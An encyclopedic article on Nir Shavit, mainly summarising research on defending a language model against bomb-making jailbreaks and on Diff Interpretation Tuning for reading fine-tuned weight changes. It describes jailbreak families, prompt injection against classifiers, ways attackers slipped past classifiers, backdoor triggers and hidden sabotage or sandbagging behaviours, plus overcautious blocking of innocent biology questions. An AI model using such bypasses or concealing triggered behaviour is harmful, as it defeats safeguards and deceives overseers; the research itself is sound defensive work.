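# Nir Shavit's work on jailbreak defense and on reading the weights of fine-tuned models

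## Nir Shavit's career and his part in AI safety research

Nir Shavit is an Israeli computer scientist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He became known for his work in concurrent computing, the study of programs that run on several processors at once and share data. He later co-founded Neural Magic, a company that made neural networks run fast on ordinary processors. He also co-authored two papers on AI safety. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether any defense could stop a language model from giving one kind of dangerous help, bomb-making instructions. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that makes a language model describe in ordinary sentences how further training changed it.

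Shavit is not the lead author of either the jailbreak defense paper or the paper on reading the weights of fine-tuned models. He spent most of his career on other subjects and came to language models through a long project on mapping brain tissue.

### Concurrent computing

Shavit earned his first two degrees at the Technion in Haifa and his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1990. He taught at Tel Aviv University before moving to MIT in 2011.

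The basic difficulty in his first field is that processors working on the same data at the same time can interfere with each other. Suppose two people each withdraw 20 dollars from a joint bank account at the same instant, using different cash machines. Both machines read a balance of 100 dollars, subtract 20 and write back 80, so the bank has paid out 40 dollars but recorded only 20. Programmers usually prevent this with locks, which make one processor wait until the other is done. Locks are easy to get wrong because two processors can each hold a lock that the other needs, and then neither can continue. With transactions, the programmer instead marks a block of code, and the system makes it appear to run in a single step, so no other processor can read its partial results.

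Databases had long used transactions, but as Tarbox recounts in *Maurice Herlihy Wins Second Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize* (2012), computer scientists thought them too heavy to build into hardware or general-purpose programming languages. Maurice Herlihy and Eliot Moss published a hardware design in 1993. Shavit and Dan Touitou then showed how to implement transactions in software in their paper "Software Transactional Memory". All four shared the 2012 Dijkstra Prize, which goes to papers on distributed computing whose influence has lasted at least ten years. By then other researchers had cited the Shavit and Touitou paper almost 1,000 times, and at least four major C++ compilers supported transactional memory, according to the award announcement quoted by Gianchandani in *Four Researchers Honored With 2012 Dijkstra Prize* (2012).

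Shavit's earlier prize was for a method of proof. Herlihy and Shavit wanted to know which tasks a group of processors can complete when each runs at an unpredictable speed and none may wait for another. A direct approach requires tracking every order in which the processors' steps might interleave. In "The Topological Structure of Asynchronous Computation" (1999), they instead represented all the possible outcomes as one fixed geometric object and studied its shape.

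For example, two processors, P and Q, start with the values 0 and 1 and must agree on one of them. Each writes its value to shared memory and then looks for the other's. If P finishes before Q begins, P sees only 0 and must answer 0, while Q sees both values. If they overlap, both see both values. If Q finishes before P begins, Q sees only 1 and must answer 1, while P sees both. Each thing a processor can have seen can be drawn as a point, with two points joined if they can occur in the same run. The points form a chain: P alone, Q with both, P with both, Q alone. Processors at joined points must give the same answer, so the whole chain must have one answer, but one end requires 0 and the other requires 1. No program can therefore do the task, and more rounds of reading and writing only lengthen the chain.

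Researchers already knew the answer for a case this small. With more processors, the chain becomes a higher-dimensional shape, and topology, the mathematics of connectedness and holes, has tools for such shapes. Herlihy and Shavit shared the 2004 Gödel Prize with Michael Saks and Fotios Zaharoglou, who had taken a related approach. The citation, which Bein posted in *2004 Gödel Prize* (2004), lists two of the tasks that the method showed to be impossible. One is set agreement, in which the processors may end with at most a fixed number of different values. The other is renaming, in which each must pick a different name from a short list.

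Herlihy and Shavit then taught these principles to working programmers in a textbook, *The Art of Multiprocessor Programming* (2008), as the industry was moving to multicore chips. Herlihy, Shavit and colleagues published a second edition in 2020.

### From brain tissue to neural networks

Shavit leads two research groups at MIT, one on multiprocessor algorithms and one on computational connectomics, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile *Nir Shavit*. Researchers in connectomics map the connections between nerve cells to try to work out how brains compute. This requires electron microscope images detailed down to billionths of a meter, and computers must then trace every cell through them. The task suits someone who knows how to use many processors at once, and a 2017 paper from his laboratory is titled "A Multicore Path to Connectomics-on-Demand".

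For years the microscopes were the bottleneck. MIT News' *Using AI to optimize for rapid neural imaging* described in November 2023 how researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) had built machine learning into the imaging process. The method, SmartEM, steers a simpler and cheaper microscope as it scans, so that scanning time goes to the regions that matter. Its developers at Harvard and MIT reported a sevenfold increase in scanning speed (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Shavit co-authored a 2025 analysis of how long such scans take.

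Shavit's laboratory first used neural networks to read brain images, and soon began to study the networks themselves. His connectomics group's news list at MIT CSAIL includes a 2018 post, "Deep Learning to Study the Brain to Improve Deep Learning," and a 2020 paper on predicting how well neural networks perform as they grow. Shavit founded Neural Magic with Alexander Matveev, who had worked with him on connectomics. Dan Alistarh, a former postdoctoral researcher of Shavit's, joined them, and Red Hat, the open-source software company, later bought the firm. Red Hat Research Quarterly's author page *Nir Shavit* lists him in 2026 as an MIT professor, a member of CSAIL and a member of Red Hat's technical staff.

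### Weights, fine-tuning, inference and jailbreaks

A neural network is a very long calculation, and its *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the network does. A toy spam filter might multiply the number of times "lottery" appears in an email by 2.5, multiply the number of times "meeting" appears by −1.3, add the two results, and send the email to the junk folder if the total is high. Its weights are 2.5 and −1.3. A training program found these values by adjusting them until the filter sorted a set of old emails correctly. Large language models have billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion.

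*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset, to change its behavior or knowledge. A hospital might take a general-purpose model and train it on a few thousand of its own discharge letters, so that it writes in the hospital's format. Fine-tuning makes small changes to millions of weights, and a reader can't tell from a list of those changes what the model has learned. Goel and colleagues set out to solve that problem. They point out that people often can't read the training data instead, because it is secret or too large to work through.

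*Inference* means running a trained model to get answers, as when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe. It doesn't change the model's weights. Training is a large expense that comes before anyone uses the model, while inference costs money every time someone asks a question. Neural Magic's business was to make inference cheaper.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it or set it up to refuse. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to open a neighbor's front door without a key, but explain it when the user asks for a scene from a novel about a burglar. Jailbreaks are possible because models learn in training both to refuse some requests and to follow instructions in general, and a clever prompt can exploit the conflict between the two.

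### The papers on language models

Shavit studied that conflict between instructions in an earlier paper with Tony Wang, a member of his MIT group who had also worked on ways to beat superhuman Go programs. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Meta's Llama-2 chat model to answer factual questions truthfully but never to say a certain word. When the forbidden word was the right answer ("California", for the state with the Golden Gate Bridge), the model's odds of giving it were on average more than a thousand times lower than when the prompt forbade a wrong answer.

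To find out how the model does this, they split it into 1,057 components. They then took a component's output from a run that forbade the right answer and inserted it into a run that forbade a wrong one. About 35 components were enough to reproduce the whole effect, but they worked in different ways, and many relied on faulty shortcuts. One such shortcut was easy to exploit. With only the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model answered "California" with 96.3% probability. When the researchers described the assistant in its instructions as "from California", that probability dropped to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

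The four authors concluded that some major goals of interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside AI models, may be impossible or at least very hard to achieve. They added that this might not follow, because Llama-2 may have been too weak a model to have tidy mechanisms, or they may have divided it into the wrong parts.

Shavit has studied that second possibility theoretically. Many researchers think that networks compute in "superposition", meaning that they represent more features (recognizable properties of the input) than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. If so, examining neurons one at a time will be misleading. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Micah Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds on the resources that such computation needs. With Alistarh, they then wrote *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability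 of Neural Computation* (2025), which treats each feature as having a code, a particular set of neurons, that researchers can look for in the weights. They could not yet apply the approach to large real networks. They also remarked that their coding scheme suggests a way brain tissue might compute, which links this work to connectomics.

Shavit is the ninth of ten authors on the jailbreak paper. According to its contribution note, he was one of six people who advised on the research and gave feedback on the paper. Wang led and scoped the project and wrote the prompts for the new defense, John Hughes led the attacks on the models, and Ethan Perez led the initial direction, the note says. Wang and Hughes therefore contributed more than Shavit to the finding that every defense tested, including the new one, had at least one weakness.

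There is less evidence of Shavit's role in the paper on weight differences. Its four authors, all at MIT, are listed in the order Avichal Goel, Yoon Kim, Shavit and Wang. Goel and Wang are equal contributors and the corresponding authors. Shavit's position as third author does not show whether he contributed ideas, supervision or something else. Only Shavit and Wang are named on all three papers, starting with *Forbidden Facts*, so it is reasonable to see this line of work as at least as much Wang's as Shavit's.

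### Public statements

A search up to December 2026 found no talk, interview or open letter in which Shavit gives a view on AI risk, alignment or regulation. The media appearances listed in his MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab profile are about the sale of Neural Magic, brain imaging and lessons for AI from neurobiology.

Shavit's most recent long text in his own words is *Finding the next breakthrough*, a 2026 conversation in Red Hat's research magazine in which he interviews Alistarh about making models smaller and cheaper to run. He calls the engineering problem "kind of scary" because models need to shrink a thousandfold or more and nobody seems to have the tools. He contrasts this with the human brain, "a device with a quadrillion parameters". He also suggests that the features inside a model may be much sparser than its weights, so compression could go further if researchers could see those features.

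Shavit mostly asks about AI's future abilities rather than predicting them. He asks Alistarh whether language models will write code and invent algorithms, and Alistarh replies that high-performance code has a poetry that machines cannot yet manage. Shavit then asks whether that is really harder than the mathematics problems machines are already solving. He may doubt Alistarh's answer, though a good interviewer would have asked the question anyway.

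Shavit has co-written papers that include opinions on safety. Wang and colleagues wrote that more developed versions of their jailbreak defense might substantially reduce the risk of models engaging in clearly defined bad behaviors, but warned that the same technique could block good ones. That paper has ten authors, so it would be a mistake to quote the passage as Shavit's personal position.

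## Stopping a model from giving one kind of forbidden help

AI companies have long, loosely worded lists of behaviors they forbid in their models. In 2024, nobody could enforce such a list against determined users without making the models noticeably worse. Wang and colleagues, whose advisers included Shavit, tried to stop just one forbidden behavior, helping a user make a bomb, without weakening the model's other abilities, which looked like an easier problem.

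### Defining the failure

Their bar for harm is much higher than in earlier jailbreak studies. An answer counts as harmful only if it contains accurate, specific technical information that goes well beyond an encyclopedia's basic description and was not already in the user's message. The message and the answer together must also be enough for a middle-school student to build a lethal device. A jailbreak that produces such an answer is a *competent failure*.

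The novelty condition rules out some trivial tricks. A user can paste instructions into a chat and ask the model to repeat them, or run a search program that forces the model to output one particular string. Either trick might work even on a model with random weights, so neither shows that the information came from the model.

The defended model must also perform as well as the original on everything else. Without that requirement, a model that always returned an empty answer would solve the problem.

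The attacker has *grey-box access*, meaning they can query every part of the system and see its prompts and token probabilities (how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or piece of a word), but can't see the weights. Customers of a commercial service usually have less access, so a defense that stops this attacker would probably stop them too. Wang and colleagues also limited the attacker to $2,000 of queries, since someone with unlimited time could try every possible input.

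### Why people judge the answers

Two public tests of jailbreaks and defenses, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, use automated graders to decide which attacks worked. Wang and colleagues object that a defender could install the grader as a filter. The filter would block every answer the grader would have marked as harmful, so the defense would get a perfect score. If the grader can't recognize dangerous instructions in Welsh, the filter can't either, and those instructions would reach the user without lowering the score.

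Keeping the grader secret and letting defenders consult it only a few times would avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues decided against it because nobody has worked out how to limit or track that access properly. A defender might also learn to imitate the grader, which may differ from learning to match human judgment.

They used human judges instead, drawn from the paper's authors, with at least two agreeing on borderline cases. The judges couldn't read every answer, so a program counted the suspicious words in each one and discarded answers with too few or implausibly many. The judges then read a random sample of the rest. Some of the reported attack success rates (the share of attack attempts that the judges count as competent failures) are therefore lower bounds.

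Human judges can fail too, because a model might reply in a code they can't read and then, when they ask it for help, insist that the reply is gibberish. Wang and colleagues could not produce a working example, but they list this as a flaw in their definition.

### The defenses and the attacks

The researchers tested seven OpenAI and Anthropic models that had only the companies' ordinary safety training. They also fine-tuned three variants of GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse jailbreaks, a method called adversarial training, with attacks making up 11%, 15% and 16% of the training data. They tested five existing classifiers too, which are models that check an answer and replace it with a refusal if it looks harmful. The two based on Meta's Llama Guard 2 read both the request and the answer, while the three from HarmBench read only the answer.

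The attacks came from five families:

- 321 known jailbreaks from public collections.
- Automated rewriting, in which one language model writes an attack, sees how the target responded and tries again.
- An indirect question, written by hand, which approaches the subject without openly asking for instructions.
- Prompt injection, which gets the main model to format its answer so that the classifier mistakes part of it for something else and judges the wrong text.
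- Random suffix search, which adds a string of mostly meaningless text and alters it bit by bit, keeping the changes that bring the attack closer to success. It needs token probabilities, so the researchers could not run it on Anthropic's models.

### Results for models without a classifier

The known jailbreaks worked only on the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they succeeded 6.54% and 4.36% of the time. Automated rewriting produced competent failures in six of the seven safety-trained models, but in at most about 2% of attempts. The indirect question worked on all seven. The researchers adjusted its wording for each model and graded ten answers from each. The share that were competent failures ranged from 20% for two of the Claude 3 models to 100% for GPT-4o and one GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the strongest models of the time, one question written by a person was far more effective than hundreds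 of automated attempts.

Adversarial training protected the model against some attacks but may have made it more vulnerable to the indirect question. Across the three variants, from least to most attack data, the success rate of random suffix search fell from 97% to 51% to 0%, while that of the indirect question rose from 10% to 50% to 60%. The third variant was the safest on HarmBench's own broad test, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have picked the variant that did worst on the indirect question.

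The rise is less certain than it looks, because each figure again seems to rest on ten answers. If the first and third variants were equally weak, a gap at least as large as one success against six would occur by chance about 6% of the time. It is also unclear how hard the test was, because Wang and colleagues write in the main text that the training attacks covered bomb-making, but in an appendix that they left such requests out. If they did leave them out, the variants had to extend their refusals to a subject not covered in training.

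### Measuring a classifier

Most classifiers output a probability that an exchange is harmful, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the answer. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless answers. To measure the *benign refusal rate*, Wang and colleagues lower the threshold until the classifier blocks every successful jailbreak they have found, then count how many harmless requests it would also block. The harmless requests come from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary instructions for AI assistants.

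Suppose three jailbreaks succeed and the classifier gives them harm probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. To catch all three, the threshold has to drop to 0.3. If 16 of the 805 harmless requests score at least 0.3, the benign refusal rate is 2%. Then an attacker finds a fourth jailbreak that scores 0.02. If 306 harmless requests score at least that much, this one attack raises the rate to 38%. Wang and colleagues count a classifier as broken if its rate is above 5%.

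By this standard, all five existing classifiers stopped the known jailbreaks, but all five failed against prompt injection, with rates from 31% to 100%. The HarmBench classifier that runs on GPT-4o did worst, although it had withstood the researchers' other three attacks. They suggest that its greater ability created the new weakness, because an injected instruction only works on a model that is good at following instructions.

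### The new transcript classifier

Wang and colleagues then built a transcript classifier, a second model that reads both the request and the answer and decides whether to block the answer. It works in three steps.

First, a program converts the transcript to capitals, disables any characters that could pass for formatting, and puts the result between tags that contain a random string. An attacker can't guess the string, so they can't write a fake ending to the transcript and add instructions after it.

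GPT-4o then works through a checklist, writing out its reasoning before each yes or no. It first checks whether anyone is trying to manipulate the review, then whether the user is asking for dangerous information and whether the answer gives any.

Finally, an ordinary program, the parser, reads GPT-4o's output. It blocks the answer if any item is marked "yes", missing, or in the wrong format. An attack that keeps GPT-4o from completing the checklist in the required format therefore results in a refusal.

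The researchers also borrowed the safety factor from engineering, where a bridge has to hold more than its expected load. An earlier version of the defense flagged only answers that clearly met the full definition of harm, and it missed the indirect question. The final version flags help with individual parts of the task, even when the answer falls well short of that definition.

The table gives the benign refusal rate, in percent, for each classifier and attack.

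| Attack | Llama Guard 2, short prompt | Llama Guard 2, full prompt | HarmBench, Mistral | HarmBench, Llama 2 | HarmBench, GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Automated rewriting | 5.83 | 6.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Indirect question | 21.73 | 18.26 | 96.39 | 6.08 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Prompt injection | 37.88 | 36.52 | 30.68 | 65.09 | 100 | 0.12 |
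| Random suffix search | 38.26 | 23.47 | 100 | 30.56 | not tested | 0.12 |

The new classifier's 0.12% corresponds to a single AlpacaEval request. Its 100% comes from one known jailbreak, out of 321, that consistently got past it. Because the checklist produces a yes or a no rather than a probability, the operator has no threshold to lower and can stop that jailbreak only by blocking everything.

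### How far to trust the comparison

The 100% figure understates the classifier's performance, but "one in 321" overstates it because most of the 321 attacks failed even without a classifier. Without one, 21 of them (6.54%) worked on the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in this test. If the missed jailbreak was among those 21, the classifier missed about 5% of the attacks it needed to catch.

Its success against the indirect question did not come from an entirely fair test either. During development, the researchers invited the public to attack the system on a website. Visitors found six attacks that worked in over 3,000 attempts, including a form of the indirect question. The researchers used these six to improve the classifier's prompt, a preparation the existing classifiers did not have.

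The automated rewriting test also relied on one of the researchers' own classifiers. They stopped an attack on an existing classifier when that classifier labeled an exchange safe and theirs labeled it unsafe, so a harmful answer that both missed would never have reached a human judge.

The most useful comparison is with the HarmBench classifier that also runs on GPT-4o. The two did about equally well on automated rewriting and the indirect question, so the tags, checklist and parser clearly helped only against prompt injection. The paper is inconsistent about that result. Wang and colleagues write in an appendix that all the classifiers they tested, including their own, are still vulnerable to prompt injection, yet their results show theirs holding at 0.12%. They may have meant the one successful jailbreak, since they argue in the same passage that jailbreaks and prompt injections are closely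 related.

The 0.12% benign refusal rate is also limited because AlpacaEval consists of general requests. A classifier for bomb-making is most likely to make mistakes with chemistry students, mining engineers and crime novelists, and the rate is weak evidence of how often it would refuse them.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Three of the paper's advisers, Mrinank Sharma, Jesse Mu and Ethan Perez, all of Anthropic, later worked on a much larger classifier project. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addressed another narrow set of behaviors, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Shavit was not an author. The overlap in people does not prove that one project grew out of the other, but the new system did what Wang and colleagues had recommended and used a fine-tuned classifier rather than relying on a hand-written prompt.

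The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language about what the model may and may not discuss. It might allow explaining high-school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify a restricted chemical. A language model without refusal training writes thousands of example requests and answers for the categories on the list. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains two classifiers on the results, one to check the user's request and one to score the answer as the model writes it. The second can stop the answer partway through.

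Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But that version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute for inference. It blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreaks in automated tests, but the human testing was done on the early version.

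Sharma and colleagues also defined success differently. The testers extracted some harmful information, which would have counted as failure in 2024, but Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because an amateur would need many correct answers in a row to build a weapon. They also used language models to grade the answers, which Wang and colleagues had rejected. They did not use the grader as the filter, so the scores are not guaranteed to be perfect, but the testers would still have missed whatever the grader missed.

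Attackers later found a gap between the two classifiers. They could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a harmless-looking document, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), again including Sharma and Perez, responded with the 2024 transcript classifier under a new name. It reads the answer together with the request.

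Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. With so few cases, the difference could easily be luck. If the two systems were equally weak, the new one would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The reasoning behind the change is stronger evidence for it than these counts.

Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the final system starts with a check that takes very little. A small formula, called a linear probe, checks for signs of harmful content in the numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. Only the exchanges that look suspicious, about 5.5%, go on to a full classifier. In a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. About 1,700 hours of attacks turned up one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. However,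 Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the paid program, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system.

The researchers also measured how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% when the researchers disguised the questions in two of the ways that beat the older classifiers. This supports the 2024 decision to count a failure only when the model gave competent help, since a model that has to answer in disguised form is often wrong.

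### Classifier defenses in late 2026

The best defenses have become much harder to beat, but many models don't have them. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Finding one for requests about biological weapons took an expert 10 minutes on one leading model and over 7 hours on another released six months later. Protection depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its safeguards, and more capable models were not reliably better protected.

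In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap when they ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields, including explosives. Random combinations of known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts chose the combinations. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

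The attacker Wang and colleagues imagined, with $2,000 to spend, could therefore have broken two of these four models several times. The other two come closer to solving the 2024 problem than anything available then, but the test is easier because a single bad answer no longer counts as failure. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. One of these is an automated method, which the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

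The question of whether one bad answer should count became political in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut the model off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass the safeguards and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

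Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that other public models could find the same flaws, and that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to the whole industry. It added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2024 results also suggest this. Fortune (2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions about two weeks later.

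By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. The company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attack that gets slightly beyond what is blocked still obtains nothing dangerous. This is the same approach as the safety factor of 2024, on a larger scale. Anthropic has also proposed rating each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

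The wide margin inconvenienced users. When a biology question looked suspicious, Fable 5 passed it to a weaker model, and this happened to questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these handovers by about 85%, which suggests that most of them had been unnecessary.

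## Getting a fine-tuned model to report what changed in its weights

Suppose a company finds a customer-service model on a public website. The page names the open model it was fine-tuned from but doesn't provide the training data. The company can download both models and subtract the original's weights from the fine-tuned model's. The result, called the *weight diff*, may only improve how the model handles refunds, or it may make the model leak passwords when a user types a certain phrase.

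Goel and colleagues, including Shavit, call this task WeightDiffQA. The task is to take an original model, a fine-tuned version of it and a plain-language question about how they differ, and answer the question correctly.

WeightDiffQA is easier to score than most attempts to look inside a network, because researchers can choose the answer first, fine-tune a model to make it true, and then ask the question. If a researcher claims that a certain neuron stands for deception, there is no known answer to check the claim against. But in WeightDiffQA, the known answer covers only the change the researchers intended. Fine-tuning a model to talk about basketball may also make it chattier, and a researcher who expected "basketball" would mark "chattier" wrong.

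### How Diff Interpretation Tuning works

Asking a fine-tuned model what it has learned rarely works. Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), gets the model to answer by adding a *LoRA adapter*, which changes a model's weights using far fewer numbers than the weights themselves contain. One layer's weights might form a grid of 4,000 by 4,000, or 16 million numbers. A LoRA adapter adds a second grid of the same size, the product of two thin ones. At rank 1, the thin grids are a single column and a single row, so 8,000 numbers determine all 16 million changes. Higher ranks use more columns and rows and allow more complicated changes.

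The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a question and its answer, such as "What topic have you been trained on?" and "Harry Potter".
2. Have an ordinary language model write training data that makes the answer true, for example by telling it to reply as a Harry Potter fan.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on that data.
4. Repeat this thousands of times with different answers.
5. Train one adapter that makes every one of these fine-tuned models give its own right answer.

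The last step minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log P_{M_i\oplus A}\left(y_{i,t}\mid q_i,\; y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here *A* is the adapter, the only thing training changes, and *n* is the number of fine-tuned models. *M* with the index *i* is one of those models, and ⊕ means adding the adapter's changes to that model's weights. The question is *q*, and the right answer, *y*, is *T* tokens long. *P* is the probability the combined model assigns to the next token of the right answer, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 100%, and 4.6 if the probability is 1%.

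DIT uses the original model to interpret a weight diff because that model already uses the diff whenever the two run together. A separate model trained to read weight diffs would need some way to translate millions of numbers into its input.

### One hidden topic from start to finish

One of the test topics was the NBA. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 270 general questions in the role of a big NBA fan who mentions the league in every reply. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on these answers, but hid the behavior behind a *trigger*, a phrase that switches on behavior the model doesn't otherwise show. In their example, the trigger was "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three digits. A penalty during training kept the model close to the original whenever the code was wrong or missing. The model compared language models to the star players on an NBA team when given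 the right code, but answered normally when the code was wrong.

The researchers had trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 other topics. They added it to the basketball model and asked, without giving a code, "What topic were you trained on?" OpenAI's o4-mini compared the reply with the true topic and scored their similarity from 1 (little in common) to 5 (nearly identical). For example, "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the topic was art exhibitions, and "Looping" scored 2 when the topic was the Möbius strip.

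The researchers made 4,760 weight diffs and held out 100 for testing. For Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, each diff took about 29 seconds to make on one data-center chip and cost under 2 cents.

### Results

The table gives average scores on Qwen3-4B. For "twenty questions", the researchers ran the fine-tuned model without the adapter, asked it 20 questions, and had o4-mini guess from its replies.

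| Test | DIT | Asking directly | Twenty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic, number-code trigger | 4.76 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| Hidden topic, invisible character at the start | 4.66 | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| Hidden topic, invisible character anywhere | 4.58 | 1.23 | 2.31 |
| Hidden topic, rank-64 weight diff | 4.79 | 1.21 | 1.69 |
| Hidden topic, all weights fine-tuned | 2.75 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| News headline | 4.22 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
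| Hidden topic, adapter from the news task | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| News headline, adapter from the topic task | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.98 |

When the researchers put the right code in front of all twenty questions, that method scored 4.73. DIT therefore did about as well as an examiner who already knew the trigger. A GPT-5.1 agent that could question both the original and fine-tuned models did worse than the plain twenty questions, and raising its limit from 20 queries to 100 barely helped.

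The invisible-character tests used triggers the adapter had never seen in training, so it had not simply learned to imitate number codes. It also worked on rank-64 diffs, though it had been trained only on rank-1 diffs. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight freely, was harder. The Qwen models had learned their topics, since asking them twenty questions with the trigger still scored 4.53, but DIT often failed to name those topics. On Gemma3-4B, a Google model of similar size, DIT scored 4.58 on the same test.

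For the news test, GPT-4o mini wrote 100 stories for each of 8,860 headlines, spreading each headline's content over many sentences so that no single sentence revealed it. DIT had to recover the headline. Its advantage was smaller here because nothing in these fine-tuned models was hidden. DIT scored 4.22, compared with 3.65 for a method in which the fine-tuned model wrote a story and o4-mini summarized it.

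The scoring is also lenient about some errors. For a headline about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, DIT scored 5 even though it added that more than 10,000 people had watched, which the headline doesn't mention. It scored 3 for reporting that officials had delayed road repairs, when they had in fact taken money from a library to repair roads.

### Where DIT fails

The last two rows of the table matter most to the company with the downloaded model. An adapter trained to report hidden topics is close to useless on news, and vice versa. The company doesn't know what kind of change it is looking for, so it can't choose the right adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to a training set that was too small and too uniform, and they expect more variety to help.

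DIT also can't report triggers. The researchers trained new adapters to name the three-digit code instead of the topic. The adapters got 0 of 100 right on each of five models, where random guessing would get about one in a thousand right.

Goel and colleagues' explanation, which they call partly speculation, is that finding a trigger may be a harder kind of problem. They compare it to a short program that scrambles its input with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and prints "yes" only if the result matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that some input makes it print "yes", but finding that input is very hard. A model might similarly contain a detector that recognizes the code without storing it in readable form. This explains less than it seems to, since there are only a thousand three-digit codes and an examiner who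 knew the format could try them all.

In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), other researchers trained models with hidden behaviors to propose, by trial and error, the phrases that trigger those behaviors. The models' scores for stating the trigger reached 0.54 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, across five kinds of hidden behavior. With ordinary supervised training, the kind DIT uses, scores were no higher than 0.008. Testing a proposed phrase requires some idea of the behavior it should trigger, which DIT might provide.

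Even when DIT gives an answer, nothing in the answer shows whether it is right. Goel and colleagues warned in their LessWrong post that a model may make things up or, more speculatively, deceive.

### Training on more kinds of change

The expectation that variety would help was partly right. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built directly on DIT in *Introspection Adapters*. They made about 680 training models, far fewer than Goel and colleagues, but gave them eight kinds of behavior, including deliberately poor performance on tests and sabotage that only certain requests set off. They also used a larger model, with 70 billion weights, and added a stage that trains the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones. They found that the larger model was the most important of these changes.

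Their main test was *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secretly favoring one country's interests. All 56 were trained not to confess. An AI investigator questions each model with the help of one auditing tool and makes ten guesses at its hidden behavior. It succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that looks inside the model.

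A smaller experiment, on a model with 14 billion weights, comes closest to directly testing the effect of DIT's narrow training. Adapters trained on one kind of behavior described the AuditBench behaviors correctly 1.9% of the time. Training on five kinds raised this to 10%, and adding more kinds did not help.

The adapter did not solve the trigger problem. Using an attack that DIT's co-author Tony Wang had helped devise, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher but refuse them in plain English. The adapter's output revealed the loss of refusals in seven of the nine models at least once, but never mentioned the cipher.

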